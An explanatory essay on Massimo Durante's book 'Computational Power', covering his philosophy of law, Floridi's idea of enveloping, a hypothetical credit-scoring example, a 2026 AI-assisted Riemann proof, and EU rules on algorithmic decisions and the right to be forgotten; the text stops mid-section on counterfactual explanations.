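# Massimo Durante's "Computational Power": how digital technology reshapes law, society and knowledge

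## The book and the work that led to it, 2001 to 2021

*Computational Power: The Impact of ICT on Law, Society and Knowledge* is a book by Massimo Durante, a philosopher of law at the University of Turin. Routledge published it in 2021, two years after the Italian original. The title refers to a power that people exercise, not to processor speed. In the publisher's description, Durante argues that they do so by adapting the world, and their representation of reality, to the way computers, networks and software (information and communication technologies, or ICT) work. He adds that this power often ends up in few hands, and that it is up to people to reaffirm the values and rules that could turn a fight between enemies into a fair competition.

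Durante teaches philosophy of law and legal informatics, according to *Massimo Durante*, a profile from Nexa, the internet research centre in Turin where he is a fellow. Philosophers of law ask what law is, why it binds anyone, and how it differs from other ways of getting people to behave. Legal informatics, an academic subject well established in Italy, covers both lawyers' use of computers and the law about computers.

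In these fields, "legal normativity" means the way law guides conduct through rules that people can understand, follow, break and contest. "Techno-regulation" means guiding conduct through the design of a technology, which can make an act impossible instead of forbidding it. Driving illustrates the difference, though Durante does not use this example in the papers discussed below. A driver can read a sign that sets a limit of 50 kilometres an hour and still do 70. A police officer may then stop her, she may plead that her passenger was bleeding, and a judge may accept or reject the plea. If a device in the car holds it to 50, she commits no offence and nobody hears her reasons for wanting to go faster. If the device has the wrong limit for that road, she discovers the error while driving and has nobody there to contest it with.

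The American lawyer Lawrence Lessig made the comparison famous in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). It is usually shortened to "code is law". *Iron Laws of Cyberspace*, a talk on the website of the Society for Computers and Law, lists this slogan first among six "questionable maxims".

### From Levinas to Floridi

Durante's early work was in philosophy, far from technology. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) lists two doctorates from 2001, one in philosophy of law at Turin and one in the history of philosophy at the Sorbonne. His first two books, *Comunità e alterità nell'opera di Emmanuel Levinas* (2001) and *La fenomenologia della legge* (2002), are both about Emmanuel Levinas (1906–1995), the French philosopher who put ethics before every other branch of philosophy. Both have "the third" in their subtitles. For Levinas, ethics begins when one person faces another and is answerable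 to that other without limit. When a third person appears, the first cannot owe everything to both and has to compare, weigh and judge, and this need gives rise to justice, law and institutions.

None of that is about computers, but the two interests overlapped by 2002, when Durante held a ten-month research post at Turin on "normative information and legal order in the technological society". *Il futuro del Web*, on ethics, law and decentralisation online, followed in 2007. In 2011, *The Question of the Third* brought the old theme into the new subject by proposing a new social contract for the networked information society. Durante wrote there that it is prudent to speak of technology's social "impact", because the word leaves open whether people govern the change or technology determines it. He added that on either reading the word still depends on the modern division between subject and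 object. He nevertheless used it in the subtitle of the 2021 book.

The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi gave Durante a vocabulary for all this. Floridi's philosophy of information describes the world, and the people in it, in terms of information. Durante translated three of Floridi's books into Italian: *Infosfera* (2009), *La rivoluzione dell'informazione* (2012) and *La quarta rivoluzione* (2017). Floridi also contributed to the 530-page manual of legal informatics that Durante edited with his Turin colleague Ugo Pagallo in 2012.

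Floridi's central term is *infosphere*, the whole environment of informational entities, their properties, processes and relations. It is larger than cyberspace because it includes offline and analogue information, such as a paper land register. Floridi holds that digital technologies "re-ontologize" this environment, meaning that they change its intrinsic nature, whereas ordinary engineering would only rebuild it. In a passage that Durante (2011) quotes in *Normativity, Constructionism, and Constraining Affordances*, Floridi says that the criterion for existence changes too. The Greeks thought that only the unchanging fully exists, modern philosophers asked whether the senses could perceive a thing, and Floridi asks whether anything can interact with it.

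### Law as mediation

Durante first presented *Re-designing the Role of Law in the Information Society* as a talk in Fiesole in October 2008. It appeared in a conference volume in 2009 and in the *European Journal of Legal Studies* in 2010. He opposes the view that technology will overtake law or dictate its content.

Durante describes law as a form of knowledge as well as a way to control trouble. Lawyers have long distinguished what is from what ought to be, and questions of fact from questions of law. Their categories resemble a map, which lets people find their way over the ground but does not create it. In the information society, this skill has a new use in mediating between the physical world and the "virtual" one. Durante uses "mediate" to mean making it possible to represent one thing in terms of another, so that people have something stable to rely on.

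His example is the theft of an online identity. When a court punishes the thief, it also sets the conditions under which people may rely on the data that make up someone's online identity, and so gives that identity some substance in the physical world. The mediation here works by assigning responsibility. When a person's online act has effects elsewhere, a court has to decide whether those effects were foreseeable enough for the person to answer for them.

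Mediation also works in the other direction, since people make real decisions based on information they find online and need some norm for what is reasonable to believe. The norm need not come from a state. Durante describes the discussion site Slashdot, where anyone could post, chosen users moderated the posts, and other users then judged the moderators. He likes the principle that every judgement should be open to a further judgement. In another paper of the same year, *How Does the Evolution of ICTs Change the Law?*, Durante (2010) predicted that people's sense of what is stable would come to depend on shared reliance on "a reality made of information" as well as on their common perception of physical things.

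Durante classes both legal rules and technical devices as "distrust systems". People set them up because they do not trust the agent to whom they have delegated a task, and they rely on a third party, an authority, to protect their goal. The phrase "third party" recalls Durante's two earlier books about the third, though he does not mention Levinas here. Distrust systems take considerable resources to build. They also ultimately depend on trust, because someone has to believe that the rule covers the right failures and that the authority will enforce it. In a "trust system", by contrast, the relation itself produces the norm. The trusted party is in the other's debt, and a shared record of past conduct keeps behaviour in check.

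This sorting puts the speed limit and the speed limiter on the same side. They are separated by a distinction Durante draws elsewhere in the paper, between the effects people actually foresee and the effects they may legitimately expect one another to treat as foreseeable. The limiter lets other road users predict that the car will not exceed 50, while the speed limit gives them a claim on the driver, who ought not to exceed 50 and must answer for it if she does. Durante leaves the settling of such expectations mainly to courts, which look at a case after the event.

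The argument is entirely conceptual, with identity theft and Slashdot as its main illustrations. Durante himself identifies its weak point, which is that a court can translate between the two worlds only if the people concerned share a set of meanings, and online they often do not. In his notes he cites research on how far Japanese ideas of privacy differ from Western ones. He calls the lack of shared meanings the main problem that law has to face in its new role, but he does not solve it.

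### Technology as constraint and opening

The 2011 paper is about the technological side of the comparison. Durante first rejects three ways of thinking about technology. The first is to see it as a set of tools. He objects that nobody can list in advance the ends a thing will serve; a screwdriver, for example, can be used to kill someone. He prefers to think of technology as an environment that people live in, and the second chapter of the 2021 book is named after this shift. The second is determinism, which he rejects for a reason he borrows from the legal scholar Yochai Benkler. Other things being equal, people do more of what is easy and less of what is hard, but other things are never equal, so no one can infer what a society is like from its technology. The third is to merely measure the effects of ICT, as if the change were one of quantity, which misses the change in how people experience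 and describe reality.

He offers Floridi's phrase "constraining affordances" in their place. An affordance is something that an environment offers an agent, as a chair offers a seat. Every affordance also constrains, and a constraint can make something possible. Durante takes the model of a game from the Italian philosopher Mauro Ceruti. The rules limit what players may do, but they also make the game possible. Technologies shape the surroundings in which people decide but do not determine how people respond, so people are responsible for their responses.

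The longer part of the paper is about knowledge, and in hindsight it is the part that matters most for the book. It depends on Floridi's "level of abstraction", which he defines in steps:

- A typed variable is a named item together with the set of values it may take.
- An observable is a typed variable plus a statement of which feature of the world it represents.
- A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables.

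A lender who records a borrower's income, age and missed payments has chosen a different level from a doctor who records the same person's weight and blood pressure. Neither has a picture of the person as such. Each level serves a purpose, and people can compare levels by how well they serve it, so relativism does not follow.

For Floridi, a datum is only a difference, x being distinct from y, and people can access data only through a level of abstraction. Within that level, the data allow some constructions and resist others. The lender's three variables may support a forecast of default, but not a judgement on whether the borrower had a good excuse. Data are therefore constraining affordances too. Durante follows Floridi in calling them resources for information rather than sources of it, because someone has to construct the information and can be held to account for the result. Durante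 concludes that the normativity Lessig found in code is already present in the data from which people construct information.

Before a device can hold the car to 50, an engineer has to decide what it will register, such as speed, position and perhaps the type of road. These don't include a bleeding passenger, and unlike a judge, the limiter cannot take in a fact that nobody thought of beforehand. Durante does not go this far in 2011, though his account of data leads in this direction.

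The limiter is also a hard case for Durante because it prevents an act altogether. He writes about technologies that make an act easier or harder, and he holds that their constraints leave human freedom intact. The driver can still respond, for example by setting off earlier or pulling out the fuse, but she can no longer simply disobey, and the paper does not explain what she loses when she can't.

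A second difficulty is the word "normative". *Are affordances normative?*, a later paper on the psychology of perception and not a reply to Durante, argues that affordances lack "correctness criteria", meaning that nothing about an affordance as such requires that an agent be able to get it wrong. Using one becomes a normative matter only when people judge the use by social standards. On that view the limiter is not normative, while the speed limit plainly is. The objection matters little if Durante uses "normativity" to mean whatever shapes conduct, as he mostly seems to in 2011. But so broad a sense blurs the difference between being prevented and being obliged, which a philosopher of law has most reason to keep.

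### The guide of 2017 and the two editions

Durante brought this reading of Floridi together in *Ethics, Law and the Politics of Information* (2017), a guide to Floridi's philosophy in ten chapters. The first five deal with theory, including the morality of artificial agents, and the rest with its consequences for privacy, trust, politics and law. The abstract recommends the guide to readers willing to accept that people construct their world and themselves informationally, that in doing so they become aware of their limits, and that these limits make them human. Durante also published work on legal automation and the governance of algorithms in 2016 and 2018. Floridi's idea of "enveloping", arranging an environment so that a machine of limited ability can work in it, is related to the thesis of Durante's next book.

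That book came out first in Milan, from Meltemi, as *Potere computazionale*. A bookseller's listing for the Italian edition has the date 10 October 2019, and Durante's short CV, the *Curriculum vitae breve*, puts its length at 430 pages. Later that month he gave a paper in Bangkok called "Computational Power in the Digital World". The English edition followed on 12 March 2021, at 194 pages, in Routledge's *Antinomies*, a series under the editorship of Anthony Elliott for work on the cultural and institutional contradictions of the present. Both editions have the same plan:

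- an introduction on computational power itself
- chapters 1 and 2, on the information revolution and on technology's passage from instrument to environment
- chapters 3 and 4, on intelligence, artificial and human, and on memory and oblivion
- chapters 5 and 6, on data, information and knowledge, and then on truth and fake news
- chapters 7 and 8, on the governance of algorithms and on how unevenly data and rights are spread
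- chapter 9, "Exit, voice and loyalty"
- a conclusion called "The shelf of the world"

The English table of contents adds a foreword and omits no chapter. The text may still have been cut heavily, since the book fell from 430 pages to 194, but page counts also depend on format and type size, and Routledge does not describe the English text as abridged.

The publishers' descriptions did change between the Italian and English editions. The one for *Potere computazionale* (2019) ends with the claim that computational power aspires to govern society by producing specific new forms of knowledge. Routledge's version replaces that sentence with the claim that this power subverts the existing order without necessarily generating a new one, and adds a passage on concentrations of wealth, dominant positions and unjust advantages. A publisher's description is weak evidence of a book's contents, but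 the English one is in Durante's own voice, and by 2021 he was presenting the argument as one about who holds the power as well as how it works.

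## The 2019 thesis: adapting the world and our picture of it to computers

Durante starts with people delegating more and more decisions and tasks to computational systems, his general term for artificial agents, machine-learning mechanisms and algorithmic procedures. In the publisher's description of *Computational Power*, he calls this an everyday revolution, not one driven by any ambition to colonise the Moon or replace people with androids. He thinks its everyday character makes it more profound, because it alters habits that people seldom examine.

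The argument starts from the premise that a computational system can work only on what it can process. People who want its help therefore arrange the world so that the system can process more of it. They also come to picture the world in the system's terms and act on that picture. As a result, agents, habits, objects and institutions change their nature. The existing order gives way, and nothing guarantees that a new one will replace it. The description contains all of these steps except the first, for which Floridi's work supplies the reasons. It also describes people as "trying" to adapt the world, so Durante does not claim that they always succeed.

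### What kind of power this is

"Computational power" ordinarily means processor capacity. Floridi (2016), in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, uses it this way when he writes that Moore's law, the rule that the number of transistors in a computer doubles every two years, measures computational power and not intelligence. In Durante's sense, computational power depends on how far people arrange their affairs around a system, so a company with the fastest chips in the world could have little of it if nobody adapted to its systems. A bank could have a great deal with a formula that runs on an old laptop, if every borrower in the country managed their money to suit the formula. Durante (2025), in *Computational Power in the Digital World*, still treats capacity as one of the two things data processing depends on, along with a system's representation of the world.

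*AI and worldviews in the age of computational power* (Durante, 2021), a handbook chapter published in the same year as the English edition, mostly says what this power is not. In the abstract, Durante says that he does not conceive of it in material, relational or metaphysical terms, but he does not explain these words there. "Material" presumably rules out identifying the power with machines. "Relational" may refer to the usual definition in political science, in which A has power over B if A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Excluding this is odd, since Durante also asks to whom computational power belongs. Perhaps he means that people can adapt without anyone giving an order, as when a borrower changes her habits to suit a formula.

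Durante argues that computational power gives other forms of power, whether economic, political, legal, social or informational, new tools and means of expression rather than replacing them. For example, banks refused loans before they had computers, but a scoring system lets a bank refuse millions of them on grounds that no employee has weighed. Similarly, tax offices have always had the legal power to audit people, and software that ranks tax returns by how suspicious they look helps them decide whom to audit.

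This can be consistent with the claim that computational power subverts the existing order if the old kinds of power survive but the arrangements around them don't. The tax office still audits and the bank can still refuse a loan, but the bank no longer has a branch manager who could listen to an excuse. Durante also calls computational power a "vector of history", which suggests that it carries societies in a particular direction. That is hard to reconcile with his rejection of technological determinism in 2011, and the abstract doesn't address the conflict.

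### Enveloping, and what Durante adds to it

Floridi's idea of enveloping explains why delegation should lead to adaptation. In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, describes the dishwasher as a machine that comes with its envelope. Its makers have put a box around a simple mechanism, with racks that hold the plates where the water will hit them, so the mechanism does not need to tell a cup from a saucepan. A car factory is a larger envelope, since engineers design the hall around the robots.

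Floridi argues that enveloping has since spread everywhere else. He wrote in 2011 that if driverless vehicles were having less trouble getting around, it was because their surroundings suited them better, not because anyone had built an intelligent machine. He does not list the changes, but clear lane markings and detailed digital maps would be examples. His argument draws on a distinction between two aims of AI research. He thought engineers had done astoundingly well at reproducing the results of intelligent behaviour, while the attempt to produce intelligence itself had been "a dismal disappointment". IBM's Watson had just beaten human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, which he thought proved only that artefacts can be "smart without being intelligent".

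In *Enveloping the World*, Floridi (2013) complained that people still regard ICT as a set of tools when it has become an environmental force. Durante had made the same argument in 2011. One of Floridi's examples is financial markets, where machines can read all the relevant data and programs can decide and act in fractions of a second. Anyone who wants to take part has to work in a form and at a speed that suit the programs. Floridi worries that people will adjust to their technologies because this is sometimes the only way to make things work.

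Durante adds the adaptation of knowledge. He explains the difference best in a later discussion, opened by Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, of Floridi's 2023 book on the ethics of AI. He writes that the robotic notion of an envelope still has an "empirical meaning", but that people also, and "above all", structure the space in which AI systems act according to how those systems "perceive and represent the world". For example, a city adapts its surroundings when it repaints its lanes for driverless cars. If its planners then start to count as traffic only what the sensors register, so that pedestrians who avoid a dangerous crossing drop out of the figures, they have also adapted their knowledge.

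Durante's addition is smaller than it looks, because Floridi had already warned in 2011 that technologies might shape people's "conceptual" environments as well as their physical ones. In the symposium, Durante credits Floridi's later book with extending the idea from surroundings to knowledge, although Durante's own book had done so in 2019. In 2011 Floridi treated conceptual adjustment as a risk that comes with enveloping, whereas Durante treats it as half of how people exercise computational power. In the same symposium, Floridi distinguishes enveloping, which redesigns the world itself, from what the German philosopher Martin Heidegger called "enframing", a way of conceiving the world as raw material for human use. Durante's thesis covers both how people redesign the world and how they conceive it, but it doesn't depend on Heidegger's view that they conceive it as raw material.

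He also leaves the direction of the adaptation open. The Centro Nexa (2020) announcement of a seminar he gave with Floridi includes the question of who will adapt to whose representation.

### A borrower and her score

A hypothetical example shows how the adaptation of conduct and the adaptation of knowledge are connected. Anna is self-employed, lives on what she earns and has never borrowed. Her bank has delegated its lending decisions to a formula. The formula gives every applicant 500 points, then adds 2 for each month of on-time repayment and 30 if the applicant has credit and uses less than a third of it. It deducts 40 for each payment missed in the past two years. The bank lends to anyone with at least 580 points.

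Anna's score is 500, because someone who never borrows has no repayments to record. So she takes out a credit card she does not need, buys her groceries with it and pays it off every month. She gains 30 points at once and 2 more each month, reaching 580 after 25 months. She is no more careful with money than before, but the bank now has repayments it can process. If she then goes into hospital and misses a payment, the formula does not take the hospital stay into account. She loses 40 points and needs 20 months to earn them back.

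Up to this point she has only adapted her conduct. Her picture of the world changes when she starts to see a life without debt as a financial defect, and when her landlord asks for her score and no longer cares what her previous landlord thought of her. "Creditworthy", which used to mean likely to repay, now means for most purposes that she has 580 points. Meanwhile, the bank no longer employs anyone she could tell about the hospital, and it has put nothing in that person's place. This is roughly what it would mean, on a small scale, to subvert an order without generating a new one.

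Both kinds of adaptation are older than computers. Applicants used to dress up for the bank manager, and censuses and tax forms sorted people into categories for centuries. Durante partly concedes this when he writes that computational power was a long time in coming. Computers still make a difference of degree, and it can be a large one. An applicant turned down by one manager could try another with different prejudices, but that doesn't help if every bank uses the same formula. Twenty-five months of punctual payment is some evidence that Anna will repay, and probably better evidence than a manager's liking for her accent, so the formula is not simply a distortion. The thesis describes how computational power works, but showing that the result is worse than what came before takes a further argument.

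### Knowledge, truth and fake news

The book's fifth chapter covers data, information and knowledge. The seminar text from Centro Nexa describes the new knowledge as a different representation of reality, one that autonomous agents, AI systems and robots now populate, but it doesn't explain what is new about the way we know things. One possible answer is prediction without explanation. Anna's bank, for example, knows that people with her record tend to repay and doesn't need to know why. Durante certainly read about this problem, though the bibliography of *Potere computazionale* doesn't show which side he took. It lists Chris Anderson's magazine article *The end of theory* (2008), which declared the scientific method obsolete in an age of abundant data, and Susan Athey's *Beyond prediction* (2017), on what prediction leaves out of policy decisions.

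The best independent support for the idea that knowledge adapts to computers is Messeri and Crockett's (2024) *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. They argue that AI tools can lead to "monocultures", in which some methods, questions and viewpoints crowd out the alternatives. Researchers may then "produce more but understand less", and believe that they understand more than they do. This is close to what Durante's thesis would predict, since a scientist who wants to use the tool has a reason to choose questions that suit it. However, Messeri and Crockett are warning of a risk and do not measure how far research has already narrowed.

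Even less is public about the sixth chapter, "Truth and fake news". A bookseller's keywords for *Computational Power* include "Epistemic Responsibility" and "Social Media Companies", and Durante's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a June 2021 talk on fake news and policies against radicalisation. The Italian bibliography also includes two essays by the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, *Truth and Politics* and *Lying in Politics*. In *Truth and Politics*, Arendt argued that constant lying makes people lose their bearings in the real world rather than believe the lies. Durante had made a related argument in 2010, that people need something stable to rely on online.

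The thesis can easily be extended to fake news. Suppose a social network ranks posts by how often users share them. Its system records sharing but has no variable for truth, just as the bank's formula has none for hospital. People who want readers learn to write what others will share, and readers come to judge what is important by what reaches them. On this view, fake news can be explained without appealing to malicious authors. Many such authors do exist, and the thesis explains little about why they lie.

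### When machines accept ordinary speech

Durante finished both editions before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Until then it was easy to find examples of people having to accommodate machines. In 2016 Floridi mocked a program from the 2015 Loebner Prize, a contest in imitating human conversation. A judge told it that a car could not fit in a parking space because "it" was too small, and asked what was too small. The program answered that it was not a walking encyclopaedia. Language models now handle such questions easily, and they accept requests in the user's own words, spelling mistakes included. If people adapted to machines because the machines were inept, they should now be able to stop adapting. Anna could write the bank a letter about her stay in hospital, and a model could read it.

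One can defend Durante by separating the conversation from the decision. If the bank still lends on points, someone has to decide how many points a week in hospital is worth, and applicants will write about hospitals once they learn that hospitals count. Anna can at least see the boxes on a paper form, but in a conversation she cannot see which of her words made the difference, so she may adapt to a guess about what counts.

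Language models also have an envelope of a sort, because they learned from text that people had already put into digital form. Much of the adapting therefore took place before anyone typed a question. Floridi wrote in 2013 that every day brought more people online, more documents and more sensors, which he summed up as "more enveloping". Alessandro Blasimme, another contributor to the Syndicate symposium, goes further and writes that digital tools do not exist for people who cannot appear to them as data. This is still true when a model can read Anna's letter, because she has to send a letter first.

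This defence is an argument about how such systems work. Neither Durante nor Floridi offers measurements of whether using language models changes what people say or think. The objection is also partly right. People no longer have to learn a machine's commands or fit a request into a menu, which was a good part of what adapting to computers meant in daily life in 2019. The claim about representation holds up better than the claim about surroundings.

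### Symbols and understanding after the Riemann proof

Durante's third chapter is titled "Artificial and human intelligence". On this subject, Floridi holds that every computer is a version of the Turing machine, the mathematical model that sets the limits of what a computer can do, and that it processes symbols without grasping what they mean. He wrote in 2016 that such a machine "has no understanding" and lacks even the intelligence of a mouse.

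It is uncertain whether Durante agrees, so it is safer to attribute the contrast to Floridi. The bookseller's keywords include "Semantic Engines", a term for machines that would handle meanings, so Durante probably discusses the contrast, but the keyword doesn't show whether he accepts it. He does not draw it in his abstracts of 2021 and 2025. In the symposium he calls AI systems "epistemic subjects", an unlikely description of mere symbol-processors, but he is explaining Floridi's views at that point.

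The 2019 thesis has become harder to defend. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". If a system with no understanding can do this, it is no longer obvious what understanding contributes to mathematics.

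Floridi answers this well by comparing chess with football. The rules of chess generate all the legal moves and no others, while the rules of football only restrict what players do with a ball they could kick anyway. In a passage that Durante quotes in the symposium, Floridi predicts that AI will be the best player on the planet wherever people can turn an activity into a game like chess. Mathematicians had already turned their work into such a game, and in this sense mathematics is a very well-made envelope. The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

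But Lean permits endless correct steps that lead nowhere, and whoever proves a famous conjecture has to find the few that lead to a proof. When people do this, mathematicians call it understanding. Floridi can decline to use the word for a machine, but then much depends on the word, as Striano observes in *Can artificial agents act?* about Floridi's later phrase "agency without intelligence". Whether solving problems amounts to intelligence or understanding probably depends on how one defines intelligence. Floridi's contrast may still be right about consciousness, which no proof can settle. But it is no longer a guide to what machines will fail at, and in 2016 Floridi used such failures as evidence for it.

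Durante's thesis depends little on whether Floridi is right here. It requires that computational systems represent the world in their own way and that people adjust to it, and a machine that understood things would still have its own representation. The Riemann proof supports the thesis. Mathematicians had to restate their definitions and theorems in Lean before a computer could check the proof. A reader going through its 17 million lines at one line a second, without sleep, would need more than six months, so people who accept the theorem because of the check have changed what they count as knowing it. The change is an improvement, since the computer does not skip steps that look obvious. The adaptation also went both ways, because the definitions in Lean came from human mathematics. Five days after the first proof, a version of 76,000 lines appeared, which would take 21 hours to read at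 the same speed and which Michael Rubinstein (November 2026) also confirmed by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

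## Law, authority and the governance of algorithms

The people who wrote the formula at Anna's bank made a rule about what she can do, without a debate or a vote. Scholars call this governance *by* algorithms, the use of algorithms to steer people. Governance *of* algorithms is the control of the algorithms themselves. *Governance by and of Algorithms on the Internet* (2020) defines it to include every public or private measure that reduces the risks or protects ethical standards and human rights. Durante devotes the book's seventh chapter to this subject. Two joint papers he had already written on it are the best guide to what his thesis means for law.

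### Plain cases and hard cases

*The Pros and Cons of Legal Automation and its Governance* (Pagallo and Durante, 2016) begins with the case for automating law. In the seventeenth century, the philosopher Leibniz hoped that people in dispute would one day pick up their pencils and say "Let us calculate". Computer scientists have partly achieved this with "legal ontologies", formal models of lawyers' concepts that allow a program to apply legal rules. Some rules are easy to build in. For example, a hospital can design its database to keep patients' names separate from their treatments, so nobody has to remember that part of data protection law. Someone still has to decide how strict the separation should be if doctors find it too much trouble. Terms like "personal data" and "security measures" are harder to formalise because their meaning depends on the context.

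Much of the case against automation concerns authority. In the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen's scheme, a legal rule provides that if someone does A, B ought to follow as a sanction. Officials must find that A happened before they impose B. With a self-enforcing technology such as the speed limiter, the effect follows from the technical instructions. Pagallo and Durante quote Lessig's warning that programmers will then set the controls over what people can read and watch, without ratification by the courts.

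Pagallo and Durante's main example is a Belgian dispute. SABAM, which manages the rights of authors, composers and music publishers, wanted a court to make the social network Netlog install a copyright filter that would check everything its users stored, indefinitely and at Netlog's expense. In February 2012 the EU Court of Justice held that EU law ruled out such an order. The filter would have been costly enough to infringe Netlog's freedom to run a business, it would have analysed every user's profile, and it might have blocked lawful posts along with unlawful ones. Pagallo and Durante point out that the ruling leaves much open, since a cheaper or more accurate filter would escape some of these objections. EU legislators used this opening in their 2019 copyright directive, which pushes content-sharing platforms towards filtering uploads. The court upheld the directive in 2022 on the understanding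 that the filters must be able to tell lawful uploads from unlawful ones.

Pagallo and Durante base the limit of automation on a distinction between plain and hard cases from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A case is plain when lawyers generally agree on how the rule applies, so that even a human judge applies it almost automatically. It is hard when they disagree about what the terms mean, how to reason from them, or which principles matter. Machines can decide the plain cases, but people should decide the hard ones, whether or not automating them is "technically feasible", and should also decide which cases are hard. This argument doesn't assume that human decisions have a meaning machines could never reproduce, which is a strength now that language models can read a statute and a pleading. How much risk a society will accept from automation depends above all on "social cohesion",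 meaning how far its members agree on the values at stake, which implies that a divided society should delegate less.

Keeping people in charge of sorting plain cases from hard ones is difficult in practice. If an official has to check whether each case is plain, the machine saves little work. If officials sort whole categories in advance, they will miss hard cases that look plain, such as a speeding offence where the driver had a bleeding passenger. Usually the person affected has to claim that her case is hard, and by then she has already lost it. She therefore needs someone with the power to reopen the decision, and several of the European rules discussed below try to provide this.

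### The standard inside the system

Durante edited a special issue of the journal *Philosophy & Technology* with the logician Marcello D'Agostino. Their introduction, *The Governance of Algorithms* (D'Agostino and Durante, 2018), sets out two problems. The "delegation problem" is how people can govern a procedure once they have handed a task over to it, including who answers for the results. Durante returned to this subject in later work on liability for AI. The "standard problem" is how to judge whether the task was worth doing and whether the solution is fair.

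Delegation makes the second problem worse. A system that takes over a task contains somebody's standard for doing it well. Once programmers have built that standard in, other people no longer see it and have little occasion to argue about it. D'Agostino and Durante describe this as a gain for "technological normativity" that reduces "social reflexivity", their term for the public interpretation, discussion and evaluation of norms. Without practice in such discussion, people may become unable to judge the system's solutions.

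D'Agostino and Durante give the example of car insurers that charge drivers with less education much more, even those with perfect records, because schooling correlates with accidents. They object that schooling has no logical and direct relation to the risk. An insurer could reply that it doesn't need one as long as the correlation holds. That is a good reply if accurate pricing is the only standard, but the public no longer discusses whether it should be. D'Agostino and Durante also anticipate half of the 2019 thesis when they observe that people conform their behaviour to the output they expect from an algorithm, "with serious distortive effects".

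D'Agostino and Durante make modest proposals, mainly for research across disciplines. The most political idea they report comes from Reuben Binns, who suggests that those who use algorithms to make decisions should justify them by principles that citizens share. They also report Bruno Lepri and colleagues' point that prejudice, tiredness and even hunger affect human decisions, so handing a decision back to a person doesn't automatically make it fairer.

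Mireille Hildebrandt, a Dutch lawyer and philosopher, gives a different reason for caution in *Code-Driven Law* (2020). Modern law is "text-driven", and because words allow more than one reading, a party can always argue for another one and a court has to settle the matter. In "code-driven" law, officials translate a norm into a program, which fixes a single reading when it is written and applies it to every case. Hildebrandt and Durante both want people to be able to contest decisions. She thinks the openness of language protects this ability, while Pagallo and Durante look to whether people agree about the case, so on their view little is lost by automating a plain one. Hildebrandt has more reason to worry, because a lawyer can reread an old statute and discover that the case was never plain, which is much harder once a program has decided it.

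### Memory and oblivion

In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed notices of a property auction to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. More than ten years later, a Google search for his name still brought them up. He wanted the links removed, and in May 2014 the EU Court of Justice ruled in his favour in *Google Spain*. The judges held that a search engine's operator is responsible for the personal data it indexes. Under certain conditions, a person can require the operator to remove a link from the results for their name, even if the page itself is lawful and stays online.

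The bookseller's keywords for *Computational Power* include this case, and the book's fourth chapter is on memory and oblivion. Durante and Pagallo had also written a chapter, "Legal Memories and the Right to Be Forgotten", for a collection on privacy. Durante's reading of the ruling is clearest in his 2017 slides on the Turin bar association's website. He takes from the legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger the idea that remembering has become the default and forgetting the exception. Online data last, so people want a right to be forgotten. The data also spread and lose their context, so people want to stop the spread and restore the context. Italy's highest court dealt with lost context in 2012, when it required an online newspaper archive to update an old story. The judges reasoned that a report that was complete and true when it appeared can become untrue in substance if nobody adds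 what happened next.

*Google Spain* fits Durante's thesis well because it concerns how a person is represented and does not dispute the facts. The auction took place, and the newspaper could keep its page about it. The judges were concerned that a list of search results under someone's name gives a structured overview of that person, which no single page does.

The ruling made Google answerable to the law, but it also gave Google a judge's task of deciding first how the law applies. Durante emphasises in his slides that Google can remove a link without hearing anyone with an opposing interest, such as the publisher. Yet the judges had asked for a fair balance between the person's rights and the public's interest in finding the information. A person whose request is refused can go to the national data protection authority or to court, but if Google agrees too readily, the readers who lose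 the link will probably never know.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its article 17 is headed "Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')". Durante reads the brackets as a sign that legislators wanted to move this right away from the balancing of interests and towards a power that people simply exercise over their data. The shift was limited, since the article makes exceptions for free expression, public health and historical research. Durante also warns that erasure affects collective memory as well as the identity of the person who asks for it.

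### Data and rights

The book's eighth chapter is about the "asymmetric distribution of data and rights". In *Confronting Data Inequality*, Fisher and Streinz (2021) treat unequal control over data as a form of inequality in itself, because data give those who control them social, economic and political power. Suppose Anna's bank holds the repayment records of 100,000 customers, while Anna has only her own. The bank can test different formulas on the records and keep the most profitable. Anna can't tell from a single record whether the formula treats self-employed people worse than employees with the same habits. The bank also gains records with each new loan, while a new competitor starts with none.

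EU legislators responded mainly with rights for individuals. Pagallo (2017), in *From Automation to Autonomous Systems*, traces a "right to explanation" to the GDPR's information duties. Under articles 13 and 14, an organisation that makes automated decisions about people must tell them so and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Article 15 lets people ask for the same information. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

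In December 2023 the EU court held in the *SCHUFA* case that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This limits how far companies can rely on the word "solely" to avoid responsibility. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a woman's score, and a bank had then refused her a loan. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. Had the court agreed, the applicant would have been left with an agency that was not responsible for the decision and a bank that could not explain the score. The ruling puts the duty on whoever sets the rule in practice, even if another company refuses the loan.

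### What a refusal tells the borrower

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for a decision to have been different. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 that companies give such explanations, which they can do without disclosing how their systems work. According to *"What if…?"-explanations*, a useful one describes the nearest alternative in which the outcome changes.

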